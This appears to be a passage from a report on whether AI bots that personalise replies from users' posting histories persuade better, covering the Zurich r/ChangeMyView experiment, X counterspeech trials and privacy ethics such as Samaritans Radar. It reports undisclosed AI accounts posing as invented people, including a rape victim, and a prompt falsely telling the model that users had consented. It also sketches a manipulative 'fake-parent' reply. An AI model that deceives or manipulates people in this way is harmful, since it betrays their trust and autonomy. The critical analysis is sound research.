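| Study | What the AI could know about each person |
|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts |
| *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* | One to nine demographic and political facts |
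| *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | Answers from the start of a survey |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion on the issue and reasons for it, plus nine other facts for some methods |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, sex, politics and religiosity |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies |
| Rahman and colleagues | Personality, demographics and values |
| Akbulut and colleagues | A description based on a long survey, or summaries of earlier conversations |

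Participants had supplied this information about themselves, so it was mostly accurate. A bot reading Sam's comments would have to find the few relevant remarks among hundreds about other things, and infer much of the information, sometimes wrongly. Facts such as age, sex and party would therefore probably add less to persuasion when drawn from a comment history than they did in the experiments.

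A history can also contain things that demographic surveys don't cover, such as Sam's reasons for keeping the road open or an argument that once changed Sam's mind. The experiments provide much less evidence about the value of this material. In the closest test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's written explanations of their opinions. This brought only a small gain, but people could also explain themselves directly in those conversations.

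Cima and colleagues used past comments but collected only ratings, and they describe the persuasiveness of personalised counterspeech as "comparatively underexplored". The University of Zurich's bots also drew on people's Reddit posts, but a field experiment on a live forum raises other problems.

A user's comment history could also help a moderator decide whom not to message. The experiments could not detect this benefit because everyone in the treated groups received a message.

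### Would stronger models gain more from personal data?

A stronger model should make better use of personal details, but it should also write better generic messages. Personalisation becomes more valuable only if personalised messages improve more than generic ones.

The *Science* experiments show no clear trend. For commercial models without a reward model, adding personal information changed persuasion by −0.20 points in the second experiment and +0.77 in the third. The third experiment included newer models, but the interval for the second experiment's estimate runs from −1.55 to 1.16, so the true effects may not differ. Yazan and colleagues used a much newer model and still found no advantage from fitting its explanations to people's backgrounds, but they restricted it to prewritten arguments and a fixed format, which left it little freedom to use personal information well.

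Generic persuasion has become stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against people with various levels of skill. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points, and beat champion debaters by 4.6 points even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The researchers had instructed the models to put information first, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. The AI's advantage over humans was significant in 46 of the 49 demographic, political and other groups examined. Much the same approach therefore worked on very different people, although another approach might have worked better on some of them.

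The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to about 51 words per message, sent at human speed, it became 4.2 points less persuasive and only tied with debaters given extra coaching.

That limit resembles conditions on Reddit, where few people would read a 294-word reply to an insult. Which fact a bot mentions matters more when it has so little space, and knowing that Sam worries about ambulances could help it choose. The 2026 experiments did not compare personalised and generic versions of the short messages, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

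## What happened when such bots were tried on real platforms?

On Reddit, undisclosed AI accounts persuaded people far more often than ordinary commenters did, but giving the AI personal data made no measurable difference. On X, a generic warning slightly reduced hateful posts, while AI replies tailored to each post did no better than generic messages and in some ways did worse. The Reddit experiment became a scandal, and both experiments have serious weaknesses.

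### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment shifts their view, they award its author a "delta", which leaves a public record of who persuaded whom. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive AI is outside the laboratory. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

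Their software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about events after 2023, and randomly assigned each one to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the model received only the post's title and text. In the personalised condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the team used a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas.

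For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts. Another model compared them in pairs, eliminating one from each pair until one was left. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and an account that appeared to belong to an ordinary user posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The team discarded those that were no longer up when they came to analyse them, which left 478.

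| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

### Did the personal data help?

The team did not report how many posts each condition had. If they were split equally, each had about 159, so the personalised comments won about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27. The headline advantage of personalisation therefore comes down to about two people. In percentage points, the difference and its 95% confidence interval are:

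1.2 ± 1.96 × √((18.0 × 82.0 + 16.8 × 83.2) / 159) ≈ 1.2 ± 8.3

The true difference could be anything from about 7 points in favour of the generic comments to more than 9 points in favour of the personalised ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1.2 points, the team would have needed about 15,600 posts in each condition, roughly a hundred times as many as they had.

Some press accounts still credited personalisation. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* headed the results "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power", although it also gave the 17% figure for generic arguments. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) described how well the personalised arguments had done against human commenters but left out the generic ones, which had done almost as well,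 so a reader would naturally conclude that the personal data had changed people's minds.

The personal data may have added so little because people on r/ChangeMyView explain their view in the post itself, so the generic version could already answer their reasons. The profile added only five broad guesses, some of them presumably wrong, and in laboratory experiments such details have added little or nothing to persuasion. The Zurich team didn't test a bot that searches someone's history for arguments that have persuaded them before.

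In the Zurich experiment, the community-aligned comments did worse than the generic ones by 7.8 points, give or take about 7.3, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Cima and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a community's own comments made replies worse. The Zurich comparison was confounded, though, because the community-aligned comments all came from one fine-tuned model, while the other two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

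### Were the bots really six times better than people?

The human figure of 2.7% covers comments that replied directly to a post, and counts a success if the poster awarded a delta anywhere in the discussion beneath. This favours the human commenters, who got credit even when someone else's follow-up persuaded the poster. But the figure averages over everyone, including people who wrote a single line, while the bots' comments had a median length of 226 words and were each the best of 16 drafts.

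The team also made a fairer comparison, with individual users who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The generic AI had a higher success rate than 98.7% of these users, and than 96.5% of the experts among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that this fits laboratory findings that AI is more persuasive than most people.

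The discarded posts are a bigger problem, because they made up 55% of the total. Posters who disliked being argued with may have been more likely to delete their posts, which would leave an unusually receptive group and make the AI's success rates too high. If deletion rates differed between conditions, the comparison would no longer be properly random either. The team did not report deletions by condition. If we assume, pessimistically, that none of the discarded posts would have led to a delta, the AI's overall success rate falls from about 15% to under 7%.

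These results were also interim, since the team wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. The Decoder gives larger totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That count probably includes comments on posts that were later deleted, and it doesn't separate the three conditions.

A delta also doesn't prove a lasting change of mind. Posters may award one for a good point that only slightly changes their view, and nobody asked them a month later what they believed. Some forum members wondered whether all the posters were human. Most importantly, these posters had asked strangers to argue with them, unlike Sam, who has just called a neighbour an idiot.

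### What the researchers hid

The posters didn't know that an AI was answering them, that they were in an experiment, or that a model had read their history to guess their age and politics. In many comments, the AI also posed as an invented person. The forum moderators' *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists examples, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

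Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the bots' comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In 657 of them (42.9%), the supposed author claimed an identity or personal experience, such as being a veteran or working in a particular job. If a third of the 1,532 comments were personalised (about 511), at least 146 of the 657 must have come from the other two conditions. That would contradict The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities belonged to the personalised condition.

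The bots' invented identities make the comparison with people harder to interpret. In an argument about surrogacy, one bot cited its experience as a surrogate mother, which an honest commenter without that experience couldn't do. Nobody outside the team can check how much such claims helped, because the released comments aren't labelled by condition.

Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46.1% of comments contained "identity targeting", which they define as references to the other person's characteristics. Their examples include mentions of teenagers and American tourists in general, so the figure is weak evidence of how often comments used something the bot knew about its reader. More usefully, they found that about three-quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, whereas earlier studies of the forum found that most human comments made no appeal to authority.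 This fits the laboratory evidence that facts persuade, although Jaidka and Ahmed did not check whether the bots' facts were true.

The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was harmless, and that none advocated a harmful position. Yet The Decoder found an account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. It also found that the team's instructions had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

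According to the abstract, users never said they suspected that an AI had written the comments, and the team concluded that bots could blend into online communities. However, only 13 of the team's 34 accounts were still active when the moderators published their list in April 2025. Reddit had removed the others for breaking its terms of service, though not necessarily because it had recognised them as AI.

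### The objections and what followed

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, about it. The moderators told the forum on 26 April. Their rules prohibit undisclosed AI, and they said they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from arguments based on people's values, which the university's ethics commission had approved, to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting the commission again. They asked the university to apologise, conduct an internal review, advise against publication and require researchers to get moderators' permission.

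The university replied that the commission had formally warned the lead researcher and would in future coordinate with communities before such experiments. But it called the risks "minimal" and considered the findings too important to suppress. According to The Atlantic, the commission can advise researchers but can't stop a study. It had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules.

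The researchers argued that participants had to be unaware of the AI, because a malicious operator wouldn't announce a bot either. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the AI from individual posters, but it doesn't explain why the team hid the experiment from the moderators, who could have kept it secret. Foote and colleagues got moderators' agreement first. The team also didn't need to invent a rape victim to test whether knowing someone's age and politics makes an argument more persuasive.

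The moderators say they would have refused permission, which would have kept the experiment off that forum. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That design avoids experimenting on people without their consent, but it can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes two researchers who disagreed that the risk was low. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado said the users' reactions already showed harm. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was concerned about the forum itself, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people. The university's assessment mentioned trauma to individuals, but a loss of trust affects everyone in the forum, including people no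 bot answered, and getting consent from each poster wouldn't prevent it.

Reddit banned the accounts and called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the company was considering legal action. The team at first refused to withhold its results but agreed to within days of the moderators' announcement. Research Live reported in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. One researcher told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

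Neither Reddit nor the university seems to have announced any outcome of the legal demands by late 2026. The comments are public and researchers still study them, but nobody can reanalyse the effect of personalisation without the labels and the record of deletions.

### Replies to hateful posts on X

An intervention bot usually has to address people who don't want a reply. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested such replies on 2,664 X users who had posted hateful content in June and July 2024. They randomly assigned each user to receive either no reply or one of four kinds of reply.

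Two kinds of reply were generic and written in advance. One asked the user to empathise with the people under attack, and the other warned that hateful posts could have consequences, such as damage to the user's reputation. The other two kinds used the same strategies, but Llama 3 wrote each reply to fit the hateful post, without personalising it to the user.

The team then followed the users for two weeks.

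| Reply | Deleted the hateful post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Generic, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjustment for users' earlier behaviour, the generic warning reduced later hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about 11%, compared with no reply. No other kind of reply reduced them significantly. Users who got a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who got the generic warning. Compared with no reply, tailored appeals to empathy made users less likely to delete the post. They also led to more toxicity than the generic appeals. None of the four kinds of reply changed toxicity significantly compared with no reply.

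The experiment found no evidence that tailoring helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The team made 18 main comparisons, and four were statistically significant, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the replies had no effect, about one comparison in 20 would still be significant by chance. A common correction for making 18 comparisons would require a *p*-value below about 0.003, and none of them met that threshold. The difference between the two kinds of warning was also no longer significant when the team allowed for different effects on X's paying subscribers.

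People also wrote the generic messages, while Llama 3 wrote the tailored ones, so users may have reacted to the AI's style rather than to the tailoring. Bär and colleagues suspect that some users recognised and resented that style. Testing a generic message written by Llama 3, or a Llama 3 reply meant for somebody else's post, would have separated the effect of style from that of tailoring.

The team took more precautions than the one in Zurich. They checked by hand that each post was hateful and that each reply had a suitable tone, told users about the experiment afterwards, and removed the data of 15 who opted out. But they too used accounts that looked like ordinary people's, with ordinary usernames and posts about sunsets. They argued that users had given informed consent to public replies by accepting X's terms of service, but accepting that strangers may reply to a post is very different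 from agreeing to be in an experiment.

### A bot that admitted to being an AI

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a YouTube trial with much more disclosure. The account's profile said that it was an AI agent that checked facts and tried to start constructive debates. It commented on videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", online communities focused on masculinity and often hostile to feminism.

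YouTube removed many of the first comments, probably because they contained links or openly came from a bot. Later comments stayed up more often. Some got no response, while others started debates or drew likes and agreeing replies. One user answered "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and didn't engage further.

The trial had no control group and didn't measure anyone's beliefs, so it can't show how much disclosure reduces persuasion. It does show a practical problem, which is that operators have a reason to hide that their accounts are bots if a platform's spam filter treats disclosed bots as spam.

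### Do laboratory results carry over to ordinary life?

In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But researchers had recruited the participants, and the debate in 2026 has mostly been about whether anyone would have these conversations without being recruited.

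Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI-written arguments cost almost nothing to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which keeps the saving much smaller than it would otherwise be.

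Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should see it working by now, and he finds no evidence that it is. That inference depends on our ability to notice such persuasion. The Zurich accounts argued with people for four months, and the public learned of it because the researchers disclosed it. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of AI being used for false identities, extremist recruitment and influence operations, but these reports don't show how many people the AI persuaded.

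*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) provides the best direct evidence, from a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

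Timing might explain part of this gap, since the effect of a conversation fades. In one of the British experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation in Kalla's experiment faded at the same rate, it would still be about four times the effect of eight weeks of quiet persuasion.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. This argument applies less to a bot that replies unprompted, although such a bot still can't make anyone read its reply or answer it.

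A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The average effect on everyone a bot contacts is about the share who engage multiplied by the effect on those who do, if the rest are unaffected. About 12% of the people whom Foote and colleagues invited talked with their chatbot. If a conversation moves those people by 8.5 points, as generic AI did in the large British experiments, the average across everyone invited is about 1 point:

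0.12 × 8.5 ≈ 1.0

The extra 0.43 points from personal data in those experiments would add only 0.05 to this average. If mentioning something familiar instead persuaded 15% of people to engage, the average would rise by about 0.26 points, five times as much, even if the arguments were no better. The average could also fall if people found the mention unsettling and closed the window.

Experiments that pay people to finish a conversation are badly suited to measuring how often people choose to reply to a bot. The Zurich experiment could have measured this because its posters were free to ignore any comment, but the team reported only the deltas awarded in each condition, not how often people replied.

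## Is it wrong to profile people from what they post in public?

Sam wrote about insomnia and overdrafts on public pages. If a thoughtful neighbour had read those posts before answering Sam's insult, it is hard to say what rule the neighbour would have broken. A bot could also read them in order to treat Sam more considerately, and nobody needs permission to read what other people have published. A bot that doesn't read someone's posts may make a careless joke to a person who was bereaved last week.

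Researchers who study Reddit have defended their work in similar terms. *Patterns of Routes of Administration and Drug Tampering for Nonmedical Opioid Consumption* (2021), which analysed forums about opioids, points out that the forums had no passwords and thousands of subscribers, and that users knew their posts were public. *PANDORA Talks* (2020), which describes a large collection of Reddit histories, says users consented to their posts being public when they accepted Reddit's user agreement.

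But these researchers only studied the posts and didn't reply to anyone. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of a forum for people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, explains that it falls outside the US definition of research on human subjects because it analysed archived public data, didn't intervene in anyone's life, and collected no usernames or posting histories. A personalised intervention bot, by contrast, collects a person's posting history and then intervenes. The ADHD researchers also accepted that people still have an interest in privacy after posting publicly. They left out deleted posts, paraphrased the rest, and checked that search engines couldn't trace the paraphrases back to the originals.

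The user agreement adds little to the case for profiling. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), which profiled users who had reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, notes that Reddit's privacy policy lets outsiders copy posts, but that it is unclear how aware users are of this. Helen Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that better-written policies won't solve the problem, because a policy that explains every use of the data is too long to read, and a short one leaves out details that matter to people.

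### Samaritans Radar

The British suicide prevention charity Samaritans acted on the argument that anyone may use public posts when it launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. The free application gave Twitter users a "second chance" to see worrying tweets from friends (Samaritans, 2014). It searched the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. When it found any, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

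Nobody told the people whose tweets the Samaritans Radar app searched, or asked for their agreement. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the app was monitoring more than 900,000 accounts by the day after its launch. The charity Samaritans said on its website that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue".

Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems, the group the charity most wanted to help. They warned that the app could drive people away from Twitter, where they had found support, or make them censor what they wrote. Bullies could also sign up and learn when someone was at their lowest. According to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, some said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, after nine days, and apologised a week later. It closed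 the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

The UK's data protection regulator wrote to the charity that December, in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It accepted that Samaritans had meant well, but concluded that the app had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with the law. It said that an email from Samaritans "carries a lot of weight", so a friend would read a flagged tweet differently from the original. The charity's good reputation therefore made a false alarm more serious. Press reports suggested that only 4% of the app's alerts that someone might be struggling were genuine. Samaritans had tested the app on many people, but most of them were connected to the project.

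The regulator knew of no complaints that anyone had suffered damage in those nine days, so the case is evidence of what people objected to, not of measured harm. Radar also alerted other people, whereas Sam's bot would address Sam. But Radar looked for distress in individual tweets, while a personalised bot can combine years of posts.

### The norms of the place where people shared something

Samaritans was right that the tweets were public, but its critics denied that this settled the matter. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) had already set out a theory that explains their objection. It holds that passing information on breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, patients expect their doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not to sell the details to a marketing company.

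Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the condition on which it is passed on, such as confidentiality or consent). Four of these change when a bot uses Sam's question about an overdraft in the politics forum.

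| Feature | Sam asks the debt forum for help | A bot mentions it in the politics forum |
|---|---|---|
| Person it is about | Sam | Sam |
| Sender | Sam | The bot's operator |
| Recipient | People seeking or giving advice on debt | Sam's neighbours and political opponents |
| Type of information | A question about an overdraft | A conclusion that Sam is short of money |
| Transmission principle | Sam offers it in return for advice | The operator takes it without asking, to change how Sam behaves |

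The forum is about one town, so some of those neighbours may also work out who Sam is. If the bot doesn't mention the overdraft and only softens its tone, the neighbours learn nothing, but the operator still has the information and uses it on Sam. Nissenbaum's five features don't directly cover what a recipient does with information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded that the theory needs a sixth feature to cover how information is used.

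The theory also explains why "Reddit is public" is too crude. Nissenbaum argues that the internet contains many social settings, each with its own norms. Sam's debt forum and politics forum are on the same website, but their norms differ as much as those of an advice centre and a town meeting.

A breach of norms isn't automatically wrong, because new uses of information can be valuable. Nissenbaum would compare the interests of the people affected, wider values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting. Doctors may report an infectious disease to health officials against a patient's wishes because this serves the purposes of medicine. A debt forum exists so that people can get frank advice, and they'll be less frank if their questions are later used to persuade them in political arguments. The benefit is only a slightly more persuasive reply, since personal information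 added less than half a point out of 100 in the largest experiments. The case for a bot that might prevent a suicide would be much stronger, though Radar's false alarms show that a good purpose isn't enough on its own.

Critics reply that the theory doesn't give definite answers. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis explains that people applying the theory judge a new setting by comparing it with a familiar one, and they may disagree about the comparison. An outsider taking notes on the members of a debt forum is clearly doing something wrong if the forum is like a support group in a church hall, but probably isn't if it is more like a public noticeboard. Diamantis expects that if courts adopted the theory, companies with expensive lawyers would usually win such arguments.

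That is a criticism of contextual integrity as a legal test, and Diamantis doesn't offer a better theory. But a bot's operator could exploit the same vagueness by picking whichever comparison permits the bot. Asking the forum would be fairer. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView said they would have refused the Zurich experiment. Even then, a forum's majority may overlook members whom profiling could harm more than most.

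### Putting scattered posts together

Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. At a party, a priest remarks that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest later mentions being the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark reveals much, but anyone who hears both knows that this guest is a murderer.

The same applies to Sam's posts. Readers of the parenting forum know about the young child, those on the insomnia forum about the sleepless nights, those on the debt forum about the overdraft, and those on the politics forum about the town. A bot that reads all four forums combines these details into a profile of a tired parent in a particular town who is short of money and loses their temper at night. Perhaps no human reader had put this together. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about shopping. Ten people who each glimpse your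 trolley on a different day learn much less about you than one company that records all ten trips.

One reply is that Sam linked the posts by using the same account for everything, and could have opened a separate one for each forum. Some people take this precaution. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a study of workplace surveillance, the researchers suspected that most of the Reddit posts they read came from "throwaway" accounts, which people use briefly and then abandon.

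This shows that Sam could have guarded against being profiled, but not that Sam agreed to it. Few strangers bothered to read a whole history when it took hours, so people were fairly safe without having to think about it. Language models have removed most of that protection. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examined online reactions to how easily AI agents can compile personal details and found that the most prominent keyword was "consent", even though the details were public. People who comment on such stories may be more worried than most. Throwaway accounts also make a support forum less useful, because members can't recognise someone they have helped before or find out whether their advice worked.

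The objection becomes stronger as a bot reads more posts from more places. If a bot reads Sam's last ten comments in the politics forum, it gets little that regular members couldn't have seen already. Cima and colleagues gave their model ten comments from anywhere on Reddit, so a bot using their method could draw on Sam's comments in all four forums. If Sam had hidden the posts and the bot recovered them from an archive, the operator would also override Sam's choice to hide them.

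### Guessing what people never said

A model may infer from Sam's posts about sleep and money that Sam is depressed. This exposes something Sam chose not to say or, if the inference is wrong, gives Sam a false and possibly stigmatising label. EDRi, a European digital rights group, published this objection to the Radar app, saying that the app's guesses were arguably new personal data, that their accuracy was "far from certain", and that the people concerned had not agreed to anyone producing them.

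A correct guess about someone can still intrude on their privacy. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. Customers could accept that a shop knew what they had bought and still be shocked that it knew about a pregnancy. Companies tend to assume that they may use anything they infer from legitimately obtained facts. Nissenbaum argues that an inference needs its own justification, and compares the companies' reasoning to defending a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that its ingredients are harmless.

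*What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers' use of AI companions, makes a similar distinction between public posts and the labels a language model assigned to them. The planned data release includes the post numbers, so that others can collect the same posts again, but leaves out the labels because publishing them would make it easier to profile individual teenagers.

A model is likely to make false guesses when nobody has checked it against reliable facts. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (2026) reviewed 136 studies of models that look for signs of depression, anxiety or suicide risk. The studies most often took their labels from the platform or community where people had posted, and few checked those labels against clinical evidence. A model trained this way may learn to recognise people who post in a depression forum, including worried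 relatives. If a bot then treats Sam as depressed without saying so, Sam cannot correct it.

Defenders of inference reply that a human reader of Sam's posts would also suspect that Sam was exhausted, and we can't forbid people to draw conclusions. This is a good defence of a passing impression. A model that makes a guess, writes one reply and keeps nothing is closer to a human reader than a company that stores the guess for years. But the defence doesn't cover what the bot does with its guess. If it writes "I know money is tight at the moment", everyone in the thread learns what it guessed, and they may believe it.

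### Can a bot learn topics without learning secrets?

Cima and colleagues acknowledge that using people's histories raises concerns about privacy and behavioural profiling. They respond that they used only public comments and aimed to capture only topics and writing style, without inferring sensitive or protected attributes.

Their prompts don't fully support this. The instruction not to infer personal information applied only when the model summarised a user. The prompt that supplied ten of a user's past comments had no such restriction, and it produced every history-based reply that their human raters judged.

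The restriction wouldn't have kept sensitive information out anyway. A summary of Sam's interests might read "toddlers, overdrafts, insomnia, local politics". Any reader could guess at Sam's family, finances and health from that list, even though it states nothing about them. Cinus and colleagues predicted age, sex and political party from lists of forums alone, so topics can be enough to predict some traits. Writing style is easier to separate from Sam's private life. A note that Sam writes short, sarcastic sentences would help a bot choose its tone and reveal much less, although style may still hint at age or education.

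Avoiding explicit labels has some value. If a profile doesn't call Sam an insomniac, nobody can steal or sell that label. But Sam's posts about insomnia can still influence a model's replies, even if the model never writes the label down. An operator could check for this by generating replies to the same insult many times, with and without those posts in the history. If the replies differed systematically, the model would be using information about Sam's health to tailor its replies, whatever the operator intended.

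### Judging people by their groups

Suppose an operator finds that people who post in debt forums tend to react badly to warnings. Its bot might then avoid warning Sam, who posts in one, even though the evidence came from other people. Hiding Sam's history would only partly protect Sam, because one visible comment in the forum would be enough to place Sam in the group. Sam's consent wouldn't settle whether the profiling is acceptable, because the pattern depends on data from thousands of people who were never asked.

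Profilers can also invent groups. Nissenbaum describes "rural everlasting", a label that data brokers gave to older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside. These people had never formed a group, but the label could affect which adverts they saw and which discounts and prices they were offered.

A fair reply is that we can hardly judge anyone without relying on what we know about others. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from studies of other patients, and a good moderator adjusts to the tone of a forum. This reasonably defends small adjustments that do little harm when they are wrong, such as being gentler with Sam than necessary. It would not justify giving Sam fewer chances before a ban because other members of the debt forum had behaved badly. Even a gentler tone can be a mistake, because people who use mental health forums may resent a bot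 that treats them as fragile.

Profiling by membership can also damage forums, even when every guess is correct. If joining an insomnia forum affects how bots treat people elsewhere on Reddit, the safest choice is not to join. People who need support may already be hard to reach. *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression* (Ford, Curlewis and colleagues, 2019) reports a British survey that asked how low mood affected people's posting. Of the 44 who answered, 33 said they posted less when their mood was very low. Yet 31 of 44 valued support from friends on social media at those times, so they would lose something if they stopped posting altogether.

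The survey doesn't show that profiling would silence people, and Radar closed too soon for anyone to measure its effect. Still, a forum where people discuss illness and debt shouldn't depend on secrecy to stay safe. An operator might argue that members won't change their behaviour because of a bot they never notice, but that holds only until they find out about it.

### What users say they accept

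The opioid researchers said users were "fully aware" that their posts were public, but *It's Always a Losing Game* reports that people who post on social media typically don't know that researchers can use their data without explicit consent. Both could be true, because people can know that strangers may read a post without imagining that anyone will collect and analyse it. In its account of Radar, Responsible Data (2016) similarly noted that users often think of tweets as private although they are technically public.

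In 2018, Ford and colleagues surveyed 183 social media users in the UK about software that would analyse Facebook posts for signs of depression, so that charities could advertise mental health services to the people who needed them.

| Question | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Do you support the idea? | 60.0% of 160 |
| Would you consent to the analysis of your own posts? | 43.9% of 157 |
| Would you be comfortable with it without your explicit consent? | 15.3% of 157 |

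Many people therefore liked the idea in general but didn't want it applied to them, and very few would accept it without being asked first. On average, participants didn't agree that the benefits outweighed the risk to their privacy. They were only a little more comfortable with charities using the results than with businesses using them.

These figures may not represent the public. The researchers recruited partly through mental health charities, and 62% of participants had experienced symptoms of depression serious enough to consider seeking help. That makes the sample more relevant to a wellbeing bot, but these participants may feel more strongly about privacy than other people. Most of them also shared their Facebook posts only with friends, so they might object less to analysis of public posts. The survey is eight years old and predates today's language models.

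A newer but much smaller study found people more relaxed about what a model inferred from their conversations with it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), 18 participants rated their comfort with 215 such inferences at 3.97 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. Sam would probably find a bot's inferences more surprising than these participants did, because his comments were written to other people rather than to the model.

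How the information is obtained also seems to matter. *It felt more real* (2025) reports a pilot study of MiWaves, an app that adapts its interventions to each user. Participants rated their comfort with answering the app's personal questions at 4.38 out of 5. Their comfort with an app collecting data in the background averaged 6.33 out of 10 for sleep, 3.46 for location, and 2.49 for social media messages, the lowest of the six types of data. Participants may have taken "messages" to mean private ones, and they had already chosen to use a health app. Still, people who were comfortable answering the app's questions mostly didn't want it to read what they had written to others.

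## When does tailored persuasion become manipulation?

Sam might not mind a bot reading old posts and still mind what it does with them. Take Sam's worry that closing the road will delay ambulances. A bot that wants to win Sam round could send any of these replies:

- The ambulance reply points out that the barrier will open for emergency vehicles.
- The open parenting reply says that it comes from a bot that has read Sam's posts about having a young child. It then argues that closing the road would make the street safer for children.
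- The silent parenting reply makes the same argument about children but doesn't mention the posts.
- The fake-parent reply appears at three in the morning, just after Sam has posted about another sleepless night. It claims to come from a mother who is also awake with a toddler and is terrified of that road.

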